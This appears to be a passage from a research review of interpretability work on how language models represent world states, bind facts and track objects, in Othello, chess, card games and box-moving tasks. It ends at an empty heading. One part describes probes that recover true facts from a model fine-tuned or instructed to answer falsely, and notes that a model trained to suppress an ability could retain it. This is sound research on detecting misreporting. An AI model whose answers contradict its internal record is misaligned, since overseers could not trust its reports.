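The models were also very small. Li and colleagues pointed out that most people would find these tasks very simple, yet the best linear probe recovered barely half of the situations in TextWorld. Today's models are far better at the task itself. Drożdż and Heilbron asked 48 people and a range of models where objects ended up in short stories with up to three moving objects (four for the models). People chose the right place 79.3% of the time, and less often when there was more to track. A model with 410 million parameters did about as well as people, and two with about 70 billion were almost always right. These scores measure the models' answers, not how the models represent the stories.

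### Joining separate facts

*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that probes like Li and colleagues' make no special use of a proposition's parts, which makes open-ended probing difficult. For example, "Greg lives in Italy" and "Greg lives in Japan" share a person and a relation. A method that used such parts could combine them into propositions it had never been trained on.

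Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, developed such a method for Tulu-2-13b, a forward-only model with 13 billion parameters. Each of their texts gives the country, occupation and favourite food of two people. Separate probes first detect names, countries, occupations and foods at each token. The country probe, for example, has one direction in activation space for each of 16 countries and outputs the best match, or no country if every match is weak.

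After this step the method might have found Greg, Laura, Italy and Peru, but not who lives where. This is the problem of binding. Feng and colleagues built on earlier evidence that the activation at a name or attribute is roughly a sum of two parts:

$$Z_{E_k} = f_E(E_k) + b_E(k), \qquad Z_{A_k} = f_A(A_k) + b_A(k)$$

Here $f_E$ and $f_A$ represent the word itself, such as "Greg" or "Italy", and $b_E(k)$ and $b_A(k)$ mark them as belonging to pair $k$. To find where the model stores these marks, Feng and colleagues first erased the difference between the two pairs, which reduced the model to chance at matching names with countries. They then calculated which small changes to the activations of a name and a country would restore the right answer. The 50 most important directions, out of 5,120, form the binding subspace. To decode a text, the method assigns each country, occupation and food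 to the name whose activation matches it most closely in this subspace.

An interchange intervention confirmed that the model uses these directions. Swapping just this part of the activations between two names made the model give each person the other's country. The swap also worked with a third person, although Feng and colleagues had found the subspace using texts about only two people. A subspace found by the more common method of training on successful swaps did not work for a swap between the second and third people, which is a good reason to test such subspaces outside the cases used to fit them.

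On texts built from the training template, the probes recovered all six facts and no others 97% of the time. This fell to 55% when GPT-3.5 had rewritten the facts as a short story, and to 26% when the story was in Spanish. Asking the model directly gave 93% on the English stories and 40% on the Spanish ones. A more lenient measure is the Jaccard index, the number of correct facts recovered divided by the number of distinct facts in the true and recovered lists combined. One wrong fact out of six gives 5/7, or 0.71. The probes scored 0.90 on the English stories and 0.78 on the Spanish ones, where asking the model also gave 0.78. With a random subspace in place of the binding subspace, the probes never recovered all six facts, so finding the right words was not enough to recover the facts.

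### When the answers are wrong but the facts are right

Feng and colleagues then put "Always answer the opposite" at the start of each text. For the template texts, the model's answers gave all six facts correctly only 7% of the time, but the probes recovered all six 98% of the time. Because the instruction came before the facts, it could have changed how the model stored them, but it seems to have changed mainly the answers.

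In a second test, they fine-tuned the model to give wrong answers about Spanish texts. Its answers then had a Jaccard index of 0, while the probes scored 0.68, down from 0.78 before fine-tuning. The probes recovered all six facts in only 9% of texts, so the internal record was more accurate than the answers but not intact. A third test used texts that stated the gender of people in stereotypically male or female jobs. Both the answers and the probes were less accurate when the text went against the stereotype, but the drop was smaller for the probes. Some of the bias therefore seems to enter when the model joins the facts together, before it answers any question.

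A wrong answer can thus come from an error in the model's record of a situation or from a later step that misuses it, and the two faults need different remedies. Similarly, a model that wrongly predicts where Nadia will look might still represent her belief correctly. The distinction also matters for attempts to remove belief attribution, because a model trained not to answer questions about beliefs could keep the information and use it elsewhere.

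The word "correct" needs care here, because the probes read activations at the words that state the facts. Their success may show only that the model parsed "Greg lives in Italy", not that it represents this as true in any stronger sense. The binding subspace is also partly sensitive to the order in which names and attributes appear, and the probes did badly on texts with a nested order. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) describes a different binding subspace whose position varies between contexts, which suggests that a subspace fitted to one kind of text may not suit another. Feng and colleagues' texts also contain no changes, such as Greg moving from Italy to Peru, so they test whether a model joins facts, not whether it updates them.

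### Facts about the world only

Every proposition in these experiments is about the world rather than about what someone believes. Alchemy has no characters, and Greg and Laura have jobs and favourite foods but no beliefs about where the other lives. TextWorld comes closest to including a point of view, because Li and colleagues labelled facts "unknown" when the transcript gave too little evidence for them. They reasoned that a player who starts in the bedroom can't know that the refrigerator is in the kitchen. But the player and the reader of the transcript have the same information, so a probe that finds "unknown" can't distinguish what the player doesn't know from what the text doesn't establish.

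A test of belief would need a story like Nadia's, in which a probe could recover both where the keys are and where she thinks they are. Feng and colleagues' current method couldn't express the second fact because it joins each value to one name. It could attach "drawer" to Nadia or to the keys, but it couldn't record that Nadia thinks the keys are in the drawer.

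## World models in game-trained transformers

The models in the Alchemy and TextWorld experiments were pretrained on a great deal of ordinary text about containers and their contents. A transformer trained only on lists of board-game moves, by contrast, has never seen a description of the board, so it must have learned anything it represents about the board from the order of the moves. Board games also have an exact state, so a program can check a probe's prediction for every square after every move.

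### Othello from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. All trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game, so working out its colour at move 30 requires tracking the effects of earlier moves all over the board.

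In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an 8-layer transformer on Othello games. (This is a different Li from the one who ran the Alchemy experiments.) Each game was a sequence of up to 60 tokens, and each token represented the square where a player had just put a disc. The data did not include who had moved, which discs had changed colour or which squares were neighbours. They trained one version of the network on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 110,000 championship games.

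After training on random games, the network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To test for memorisation, Li and colleagues excluded all games that opened on C5, one of the four legal first moves, from another version's training data. Its error rate on games it could not have seen was still only 0.02%. This rules out memorised move sequences, but the network could still have memorised boards, because different orders of moves can produce the same board.

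They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on more than 20% of squares at every layer, not much better than probes on an untrained network. A small non-linear probe was wrong on only 1.7% at the best layer, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. Since a flexible probe can compute part of the answer itself, the intervention that followed is more informative.

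Suppose the probe reads square E6 as white. Li and colleagues adjusted the network's activations at the latest move until the probe read E6 as black, leaving the list of moves unchanged. Each adjustment was a small step of the form

$$x' = x - \alpha \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p_\theta(x), B')}{\partial x}$$

where $x$ is the activation vector, $p_\theta(x)$ is the probe's reading of it, $B'$ is the board with E6 changed, $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the reading is from $B'$, and $\alpha$ is the size of the step. They repeated this at every layer from the fourth upward, because later layers otherwise tended to restore the original colour.

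Changing one disc changes which moves are legal. Li and colleagues compared the N legal moves after each change with the network's N most probable moves, counting both the illegal moves it included and the legal ones it missed. Over 1,000 positions, the edited network averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 for the unedited network. The edit worked just as well on 1,000 boards that no legal game can produce (0.06 errors against 2.59). The network had never encountered those boards, so it must compute legal moves at least in part from its record of the squares.

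### Mine, yours or empty

The linear probes had failed because they were trained to classify discs as black or white. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) studied the same network but labelled each disc as belonging to the current player or the opponent. A linear probe was right on 99.6% of squares with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", compared with 75% with "black", "white" and "empty".

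A little algebra explains the difference. Let $c$ be a disc's colour, $+1$ for black and $-1$ for white, and let $s$ be the current player's colour, coded the same way. Then $m = cs$ is $+1$ if the disc is the current player's and $-1$ if it is the opponent's. If the network stores $m$ and $s$, the colour is $c = ms$. A linear probe can only compute weighted sums of its inputs, and no weighted sum of $m$ and $s$ equals their product. The probe can still tell empty squares from occupied ones. About 53% of squares are empty on average in these games, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colours would score about 76%, close to the 75% observed.

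Nanda and colleagues could also change the model's representation of the board by adding a single vector to the residual stream. Changing a square from "yours" to "mine" left 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without the edit, and changing it to "empty" left 0.02. They also found attention heads that attend only to every second move, and so only to one player's moves. These heads are a plausible source of the "mine"/"yours" encoding.

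A code relative to the player is relevant to belief because it is a simple form of perspective. The same black disc is "mine" at one move and "yours" at the next, although nothing in the network's training stated that there were two players. The code also lets the same rule for legal moves work for both players. But the players see the same board and cannot disagree about it. Anyone who knows the colours and whose turn it is can work out "mine" and "yours" for every square, much as a person can work out what is on the left of someone sitting opposite. Othello needs only one table, with labels that change with the turn, whereas Nadia's false belief needs its own entry in the tables for Nadia and Tom.

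The episode also shows that negative results can be misleading. A probe for whether Nadia thinks the keys are in the drawer or the bowl could fail on a model that tracks her belief, if the model stores whether her belief matches the facts rather than which location she believes.

### Seven models compared

The early work used one small architecture, but Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven models on the same data: GPT-2, BART, T5, Flan-T5, Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. When trained on the full set of random games, all seven predicted an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time. When they had to predict two moves in a row, the error rate rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%. Pretraining on language did not help much and often made the models slower to learn the game.

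Yuan and Søgaard also tested whether the models had learned similar representations. They fitted a linear map from one model's final-layer activations to another's and measured how closely the mapped vectors matched. Cosine similarities were mostly between 0.7 and 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. They consider this much stronger evidence for a world model than the probe results. That seems too generous, because the models compared had seen only 20,000 games each, and those trained on that many random games still predicted illegal moves 24 to 38% of the time. Networks can also resemble each other because they learned the same shortcuts. The study is better evidence that the ability to learn legal moves doesn't depend on one architecture.

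### Chess and the skill of the player

Nanda and colleagues' methods had worked poorly on a network trained on human Othello games, which raised the possibility that models form representations of the board only when trained on artificial data. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that the network had trained on too few games. He trained transformers to predict the next character in the written moves of 16 million human chess games. The larger one, with 50 million parameters, made legal moves 99.8% of the time.

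A linear probe on this model identified what was on each square, out of 13 possibilities, with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 74.7% on an untrained network. To delete a piece from the model's internal board, Karvonen picked one the model was about to move and subtracted the probe's vector for that piece on that square. After the deletion, 92.0% of the model's moves were legal on a board without the piece, compared with 40.5% for the unedited model, which usually tried to move the missing piece. The edit also made the positions of nearby pawns less distinct.

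Human games contain something that random games lack, which is people who play well or badly. The model never saw the players' ratings. Even so, a linear probe could tell whether the player with the white pieces had a rating below 1550 or above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% on an untrained network. (These are Elo ratings, the usual measure of strength in chess. Most players in the data were between 1550 and 1900.)

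To test whether the model uses this estimate, Karvonen averaged its activations separately over 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak ones, and took the difference as a "skill vector". He then had the model play the chess program Stockfish at its lowest level while adding or subtracting the vector. The percentages count a draw as half a win.

| Starting position | No change | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
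|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 69.6 | 72.3 | 11.9 |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7 | 43.2 | 5.9 |

More than 98% of the model's moves remained legal throughout, so subtracting the vector made it play worse without destroying its ability to make legal moves. The skill probe classified 99.4% of the games with random openings as the work of weak players. A model trained to predict what comes next should continue such games badly. Adding the vector probably counteracts part of that tendency, which would explain the second row.

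Here a network trained only on moves learned to estimate player skill, and that estimate affects its predictions. The result resembles Andreas's encyclopedia, where a network inferred the type of author, except that these data came from real people. However, skill is a stable trait, not a view of the board, and a strong player can't have a false belief about where the queen is. The variable may not even represent one player's skill. Online games usually pair people of similar strength, so the probe could be detecting the quality of the whole game. That would fit the fact that it classifies random openings with high confidence, even though no player chose those moves. Games between a strong and a weak player would show whether the model keeps a separate estimate for each.

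### Two senses of belief in games with hidden cards

Card games come closer to the problem of belief because players know different things. They also expose an ambiguity in the word. Let $z$ be the hidden cards, $h$ everything the model has seen, and $h_j$ everything player $j$ has seen. Then there are two probabilities to consider:

$$b(z) = P(z \mid h), \qquad b_j(z) = P(z \mid h_j)$$

The first, $b$, is the model's own belief about the hidden cards, a "belief state" in Shai and colleagues' sense. The second, $b_j$, is what player $j$ should think, and a model that represents it is attributing a belief to that player. Suppose Nadia bets heavily on a weak hand and Tom folds because he thinks it is strong. A model that has seen both hands has no uncertainty about Nadia's cards, but to predict Tom's fold it needs an estimate of what Tom thinks they are. In Othello and chess, both players see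 the whole board, so the distinction does not apply.

In *Emergent World Beliefs*, Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) trained a GPT-2 model on more than two million simulated hands of six-player poker. A small non-linear probe on the model's activations identified the type of hand a player held, such as a pair, with about 98% accuracy, and a linear probe reached about 80%. The type of hand follows from cards in the input, so the result shows state tracking at most. The evidence for that is weak because the more accurate probe was non-linear, and the researchers did not probe an untrained network for comparison or test an intervention on the activations.

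Their other target was equity, a hand's chance of winning given the unrevealed cards. The probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.59 with equity calculated by simulation and so accounted for about 35% of its variation. This tests the model's own belief, $b$, but it can't test $b_j$, because Kamel and colleagues hid every private card except player one's. The model and player one therefore had the same information, as the reader and the player did in TextWorld, so the right estimate was the same for both.

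Representing other players' beliefs would have done little to help a model predict the training data. The simulated players acted on their own estimated equity and on fixed habits, such as how often to bluff, and they never adapted to one another. If Tom's decision to fold doesn't depend on what he thinks Nadia believes about his cards, a model can predict it without tracking beliefs about beliefs.

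*IRumAI* (Mohan, 2026) tested whether a network could infer the cards in an opponent's hand in two-player Indian rummy. Each player holds 13 cards and draws either from a face-up pile, where the opponent can see the choice, or from a face-down deck. The network first imitated a stronger program, then learned to play by trial and error. It is a small convolutional network, not a transformer, and it learned to win rather than to predict text or moves.

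Mohan fitted a linear probe to the model's activations to predict the opponent's hidden hand. The 13 cards the probe rated most likely included 47.2% of the opponent's actual cards, compared with 37.3% for card counting, which treats every unseen card as equally likely. The probe was also better at ranking held cards above others, scoring 0.744 to card counting's 0.710 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

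The improvement is real but modest, and it may not come from anything the network learned. The network's input already lists which cards the opponent took from the face-up pile and which they discarded, and a probe on that raw input might do as well. More importantly for belief attribution, this too tests $b$, because the opponent's hand is a hidden fact about the world and estimating it doesn't require modeling what the opponent thinks.

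Rummy could provide a test of $b_j$. The opponent knows the network has a seven if the network took it from the face-up pile, but not if it drew it from the face-down deck. The network's own hand is the same in both cases. If its activations recorded the difference, and swapping that record changed its predictions of the opponent's play, that would be some evidence that it tracks what another player knows. The opponents would need to use such knowledge, which simple programs may not.

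### Good predictions from an incoherent map

The main objection to the game results is that legal moves are a poor test of a world model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example. Players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until all are full. A program that picks a column at random, without tracking the board, will choose a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

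"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" (Vafa et al., 2024) proposes two stricter tests. Compression tests whether a model allows the same continuations after two sequences of moves that lead to the same state. Distinction uses sequences that lead to different states, and tests whether the model can tell which continuations are possible from one state but not the other.

Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan. The best model, trained on random walks, nearly always gave a legal next turn, and a linear probe found the current intersection 99% of the time. The model scored well on distinction but only 0.50 out of 1 on compression. The street map implied by its routes contained streets in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. When the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the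 same rate, the resulting map looked much more like Manhattan, so random errors alone don't explain the distortions. A model trained on shortest routes was more fragile. Replacing 1% of its turns with random legal ones cut its share of valid routes from 99% to 69%.

These results show that a successful probe doesn't establish a coherent world model, but they don't show that every game-trained network lacks one. Vafa and colleagues also tested Li and colleagues' two Othello networks. The last column gives the share of games that stayed legal when 10% of the network's moves were replaced with random legal moves.

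| Training games | Compression | Distinction (precision) | Distinction (recall) | Legal games with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 97% |
| Championship | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 5% |

The network used in the best-known probing and intervention experiments passes, but the one trained on championship games fails badly, even though about 95% of the moves it predicts in ordinary games are legal.

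Part of this failure may come from the test. Compression assumes that only the board affects what comes next, which is true of random games but not of human ones. Two players can reach the same position by a clever route and a clumsy one, and Karvonen's result suggests that a good predictor should then predict different moves. This explains the collapse after detours less well, since that collapse consists of illegal moves. The amount of data probably matters too, because this network was trained on less than 1% as many games as the other. In *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction*, Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues (2025) report that such failures are uneven. They gave a transformer trained on real games sequences of random legal moves and used its attention to infer which moves had made which others possible. The transformer's next move was more likely to be legal where this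 structure was clear. This is a correlation, but it suggests the network tracks some unfamiliar games and loses track of others.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network uses its world model when it learns something new. They trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits until its predictions were almost perfect ($R^2$ above 0.9999), then trained it further to predict the force of gravity. They fitted a formula to its answers on each of five samples of solar systems and got five different laws, none of them Newton's. In one, the force depended on a single mass and not on distance.

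A similar test on Othello gave each board an arbitrary label and trained networks on a few examples. A network that represents games by their boards should give the same label to two games that reach the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the transformer trained on Othello scored 0.703, and an untrained one scored 0.708. The trained networks also tended to confuse different boards with the same legal moves.

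The interventions showed that the board can be present in the activations and affect the choice of moves, but the network may still rely on something else for a new task. The activations also contain the order of moves and much other information that further training can use. For belief attribution, the confusion between boards with the same legal moves is the more worrying finding, because a character's belief often makes no difference to the next word either. Shai and colleagues' small transformers did keep such distinctions, so not all transformers lose them.

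### A board built from local rules

A network could also represent the board accurately without computing it as a person would. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an informal report on the network trained on random games, argues that it builds the board from many independent rules, each covering a small area. One rule might be that an opposing disc on D5 changes colour if the last move was on D6 and the same player already holds D4. Nanda and colleagues' work offers some support, because in the second half of the game the network sometimes identified the legal moves correctly at an earlier layer than the whole board. Editing the internal board still changed its predictions at that stage, so it seems to use both the board and some shortcuts.

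One reply in the discussion of that report is that a collection of local rules may be close to the best this architecture can do. The network has eight layers and a game has up to 60 moves, so it can't replay the game one move at a time. It has to work out the consequences of many moves in parallel, and local rules are a reasonable way to do this. The network's representation of the board also counts as a world model, however the network computes it, because the network uses it to make predictions.

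The distinction matters for removing an ability. A network might store beliefs in one small subspace but compute them using hundreds of separate rules, such as "a person who has left the room still believes the object is in its old location". Erasing the subspace could then remove the ability, while disabling any one rule would have almost no effect.

### From boards to stories

Experiments with games show that a transformer trained only on sequences can learn to represent the situation behind them and use that representation to predict the next move. They can't show how well a language model does this for a story. Every Othello game uses the same 64 squares, so a network trained on millions of games can reserve a direction in its activations for each square. A story may involve people and objects that did not appear together in the training data, and the model has to link each one to its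 place as it reads. The contrast between networks trained on random and championship games also suggests that training on a limited sample of purposeful human behaviour may produce a much patchier world model than training on every kind of legal move.

The game experiments provide almost no evidence about belief attribution. None includes a player who missed a move and therefore has a false belief about the board, so they can't show whether a model would store that belief in the same place as the actual board state. Karvonen's skill estimate is relevant to attempts to build a model without knowledge of people. His transformer's training data contained no descriptions of players or their abilities, but the model still learned to estimate their skill because this helped it predict their moves. Removing descriptions of minds from the training data may therefore not be enough to stop a model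 from learning about the people who produced the remaining data.

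## Objects in boxes: how language models follow changes of state

*Entity Tracking in Language Models* (Kim and Schuster, 2023) introduced the standard test of whether a model can keep track of objects that are moved around in a text. In this boxes task, each text lists the contents of seven boxes, then describes up to 12 operations that put objects into a box, remove them or move them to another box. The model must then complete a sentence such as "Box 6 contains". In one example, Box 0 holds a painting and Box 1 holds a bell throughout, while the contents of the other boxes change.

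| Operation | Box 2 | Box 3 | Box 4 | Box 5 | Box 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | guitar | egg, mirror, sheet | chemical | disk, wire | glass, knife |
| 1. Move the glass from Box 6 to Box 4 | guitar | egg, mirror, sheet | chemical, glass | disk, wire | knife |
| 2. Put the gift into Box 5 | guitar | egg, mirror, sheet | chemical, glass | disk, wire, gift | knife |
| 3. Move the guitar from Box 2 to Box 6 | empty | egg, mirror, sheet | chemical, glass | disk, wire, gift | knife, guitar |
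| 4. Put the milk into Box 4 | empty | egg, mirror, sheet | chemical, glass, milk | disk, wire, gift | knife, guitar |
| 5. Remove the mirror and the sheet from Box 3 | empty | egg | chemical, glass, milk | disk, wire, gift | knife, guitar |

A reader could find the contents of Box 6 by keeping this whole table in mind and updating it after every sentence. They could also wait for the question and then look back at the sentences that mention Box 6 (the opening description and operations 1 and 3). Both methods give "the guitar and the knife", so accuracy alone can't show which one a model uses. The difference matters for belief attribution because the idea that beliefs are a larger table assumes that the model keeps a table.

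### Controls against copying

Kim and Schuster designed the task after re-examining the Alchemy experiment. They excluded beakers that had not changed and beakers that had become empty, because a word like "drain" shows that a beaker is empty regardless of what it held before. On the remaining 12.4% of beakers, the linear probe was right only 3.1% of the time. Almost all its successes on changed beakers were therefore on empty ones, so the experiment provides hardly any evidence that the model worked out new contents from old ones.

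The boxes task has no single instruction that empties a box regardless of its contents. The objects have ordinary names, such as "book" and "brain", that give no clue to which numbered box they are in. Kim and Schuster also made sure that no test text had the same pattern of objects per box as a training text, so a model couldn't succeed by filling in a memorised template.

They added three harder versions. In the first, the worked examples in the prompt share almost no words with the test text and describe things such as a furby in Container A. In the second, some operations move "the contents of Box 2" without naming the objects. In the third, there are several objects of the same kind, such as a red guitar and a blue one, so a reader has to know what is in a box to tell which guitar an operation moves.

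In early 2023 most models failed the basic version of the task. GPT-3 and Flan-T5 mostly repeated a box's initial contents. The exception was text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5, which still listed a box's contents exactly in more than a quarter of cases after seven operations had affected the box. When operations did not fully identify the objects, its accuracy fell quickly towards random guessing among the objects mentioned with the box. GPT-4 did considerably better on every version it was tested on.

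Kim and Schuster also trained the much smaller T5 on the task, and it became almost perfect. Trained only on texts with at most two operations, it still gave the right contents in more than 45% of cases with longer sequences. The same network without pretraining nearly always answered that the box was empty. T5 had evidently learned something useful for the task from ordinary pretraining.

### The effect of training on code

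All the GPT-3.5 models that Kim and Schuster tested had trained on code, and all beat the GPT-3 models. A program can change the value of a variable many times, so predicting code may give a model more practice at tracking state than predicting prose. But OpenAI had disclosed little about how it trained these models. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal, 2024) therefore compared pairs of open models, where the second was a copy of the first with further training on code.

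Further training on code clearly helped the DeepSeek model and Llama 2 13B and 70B, but it helped Llama 2 7B and Gemma 8B only slightly. Further training on mathematics gave no consistent benefit, although some of the mathematics datasets were far smaller than the code ones. The best model, an instruction-tuned 70B Code Llama, gave the correct contents for 64.9% of the boxes that at least one operation had affected.

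Code contains many variables but no characters with false beliefs, so if further training on code also improved answers about beliefs, that would be some evidence that belief attribution and state tracking share components. Kim and colleagues tested models only on the boxes task, which Drożdż and Heilbron consider closer to running a program than to reading a story.

### Binding and ordering identifiers

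To follow changes, a model must first record which object is in which box. Most research on this first step uses texts in which nothing changes. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) gave the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model short texts about people and asked which city each person lives in. In one text, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand.

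Feng and Steinhardt propose that the model adds a mark, which they call a binding identifier, to the activations at each name and country. The propositional probes are based on the same idea. For example, Alice and France get one identifier, Bob and Thailand get another, and the model answers a question about Bob by retrieving the country with the same identifier as his name.

To test this, Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the two tags by averaging over 500 texts, which cancels out the particular countries. With $b_A(0)$ and $b_A(1)$ as the tags on the first and second country, they changed the activations at the countries as follows:

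$$Z_{A_0} \rightarrow Z_{A_0} + \big(b_A(1) - b_A(0)\big), \qquad Z_{A_1} \rightarrow Z_{A_1} - \big(b_A(1) - b_A(0)\big)$$

This should give France Bob's tag and Thailand Alice's tag. Accuracy, judged against the original text, fell from at least 99% to at most 3% because the model now gave each person the other's country. Swapping the tags on the names instead had the same effect, and swapping both pairs of tags restored accuracy to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

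The tags are also fairly general. Feng and Steinhardt erased the tags in texts about three people's countries and replaced them with tags from texts about coloured shapes. The model was then right 71% of the time, compared with 88% with the task's own tags and 33% by chance. With tags from longer biographical texts, it was right only 47% of the time, and it used another mechanism for a different question-answering task.

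Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found that the tags largely encode order. In one text they gave Llama 2 7B, Box Z holds coffee, Box M a stone and Box H a map, and four more objects are in other boxes. In the model's middle layers, the activations at the box letters lie along a line in the order the boxes appear. Dai and colleagues call this position in the list an ordering identifier. They moved the activation at "Z" along the line and asked the model what Box Z contains. One step changed the answer from "coffee" to "stone", and two steps changed it to "map", but a third step gave "map" again instead of the next object.

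An ordering identifier marks something as, say, the second item in a list, not the eleventh token in the text. This helps explain why the model's answers stayed almost the same when Feng and Steinhardt also altered its information about token positions so that the two names appeared to have swapped places. The identifier seems to stay with the name once the model has assigned it.

### The circuit that retrieves the object

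Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, traced the attention heads that use this information in Llama 7B. (Prakash also led the later study of lookbacks and beliefs.) Their texts describe seven boxes whose contents never change. Suppose one begins "The apple is in Box F" and ends "Box F contains the". Four groups of heads then pass information along:

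1. Structure reader heads at the first "F" gather information from that part of the text.
2. Position detector heads at the "F" in the question attend to the first "F" and pick up the position of the right object.
3. Position transmitter heads carry this information to the final "the".
4. Value fetcher heads use it to attend to "apple" and copy the word into the prediction.

The circuit has 72 heads. When Prakash and colleagues replaced the output of each head outside the circuit with that head's average output, the model's accuracy stayed at 66%. When they kept random sets of 72 heads instead, the model got essentially nothing right. They left all the feed-forward layers intact, however, so the heads alone don't do the whole task.

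Prakash and colleagues also tested what information the middle two groups of heads carry. In one text, a book, a cup and a computer were in boxes A, B and C, and the question was about Box C. In another, a document, a pot and a cross were in boxes X, Y and Z, and the question was about Box X. When they copied the output of these heads from the first text into the second, the model tended to answer "cross", the third object in the second text. The heads had transmitted the position "third" rather than the object "computer" or the label "C". Only the value fetcher heads carried the object itself.

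The same heads accounted for 88 to 97% of the performance of three fine-tuned versions of the model. Two of these were trained on arithmetic and scored 82%, compared with 66% for the original, mainly because their value fetcher heads worked better. But the texts in that test described no changes. When Kim and colleagues gave one of these models the full boxes task, it got only 5.9% of changed boxes right, compared with 4.3% for the original.

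### Retrieval in longer lists

Order works well as a tag in short lists but becomes unreliable in longer ones. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied lists of up to 20 items in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They found that the models combine three ways of retrieving an answer, which one of their interventions separates neatly:

- The original text says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves.
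- The other text says that Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and asks what Ann loves.

The researchers copied the activation at the last token of the second text into the first. If the activation stored "the second item", the model should output "jam". If it stored "Ann", the model should output "ale", which is what Ann loves in the first text. If it already stored a pointer to the answer, "pie", the model should output "pie".

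With 20 items, the stored position determined the answer at the beginning and end of the list, but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. There it pointed to a broad area of the list, and the models relied more on the other two methods. A formula combining all three agreed with the models' predictions 95% of the time. A mechanism that researchers find in a text with two or three items may be only part of what a model uses in a longer one. The same may be true of mechanisms found in studies of stories with two characters.

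### Looking for a running table

None of these texts describes a change, so a model could answer questions about them without updating anything. Tang and colleagues did the most detailed study of texts that describe changes, asking how models follow several operations. They used CodeLlama-13B for most experiments and checked many of the results on Gemma-2-2B or Llama-3.1-70B.

Their first two hypotheses correspond to the two ways of answering the question about Box 6. If the model keeps a running table, its activations at the end of the text should contain the location of every object, whichever box the question is about. If it gathers facts only when it reaches the question, those activations should contain the contents of the queried box alone.

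Tang and colleagues trained linear probes on the residual stream at the last token before the answer. One set predicted the location of each of 100 possible objects, as either one of the seven boxes or "not present". Another set predicted only whether each object was in the queried box. Since most of the 100 objects don't appear in any given text, Tang and colleagues reported accuracy for the objects that do.

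| CodeLlama-13B, objects mentioned in the text | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Which box each object is in | below 0.3 | about 0.12 |
| Whether each object is in the queried box | near 0.9 | about 0.5 |

A third set of probes could detect whether the text had mentioned an object at all. The final token therefore holds some information about the rest of the text, but that information is not organised by box. The pattern was the same in Llama-3.1-70B.

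The 0.9 overstates how well the probes work, because most of the mentioned objects are in other boxes and a probe that always output "no" would also score well. The probes found 63% of the objects that were in the queried box, and 57% of the objects they placed there were actually there. Tang and colleagues trained other probes at the box numbers within the operations, where a model that updated its record as it read might store a box's new contents. Those probes found only 29% of the objects in the box, and only 13% of the objects they placed there were actually there. The contents of the queried box are therefore much easier to decode once the model has reached the question.

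Tang and colleagues' results suggest that, after the model reaches the question, it combines the relevant operations in parallel rather than working through them in order, one layer after another. The researchers trained probes for each of the box's past states and found that the earlier and final states became readable at around the same layers. If the model worked through the operations in order, the box's earlier contents should be easiest to decode in earlier layers and its final contents in later ones.

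These results have two weaknesses. Failing to find something with a linear probe doesn't prove that it is absent, as with the Othello network, which stored "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. The models were also often wrong. Tang and colleagues ran the probes without instructions or worked examples in the prompt. Under those conditions, CodeLlama-13B gave the exact contents of a changed box in at most 23% of cases, and Llama-3.1-70B in at most 56%, depending on the number of operations. The test across layers used only texts that the model had answered correctly, so wrong answers can't explain that result, but a model that solved the task reliably might do so differently.

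### How models add an object

Tang and colleagues then examined the operations separately. Suppose Box 1 contains a peach and the text adds "Put the watch into Box 1". For both the peach and the watch, they found a circuit with the same four groups of heads as in Llama 7B.

The two circuits use many of the same heads to carry the object's position to the final token and to retrieve the object. They share few of the heads that read the original sentences, although these heads in one circuit could largely replace those in the other. The subspace that transmits the position of the peach also works for the watch, and vice versa. The model seems to read different kinds of sentence with partly different heads but use much the same mechanism to retrieve what they describe.

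The middle claim about belief attribution similarly allows for separate components that read what people see or think and shared components that retrieve the answer.

CodeLlama had a route to each object but often failed to list them together. In texts with one such operation, its first word was a correct object 91% of the time, but it gave the complete contents only 19% of the time. It usually named only the original objects or only the added one.

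### How models remove an object

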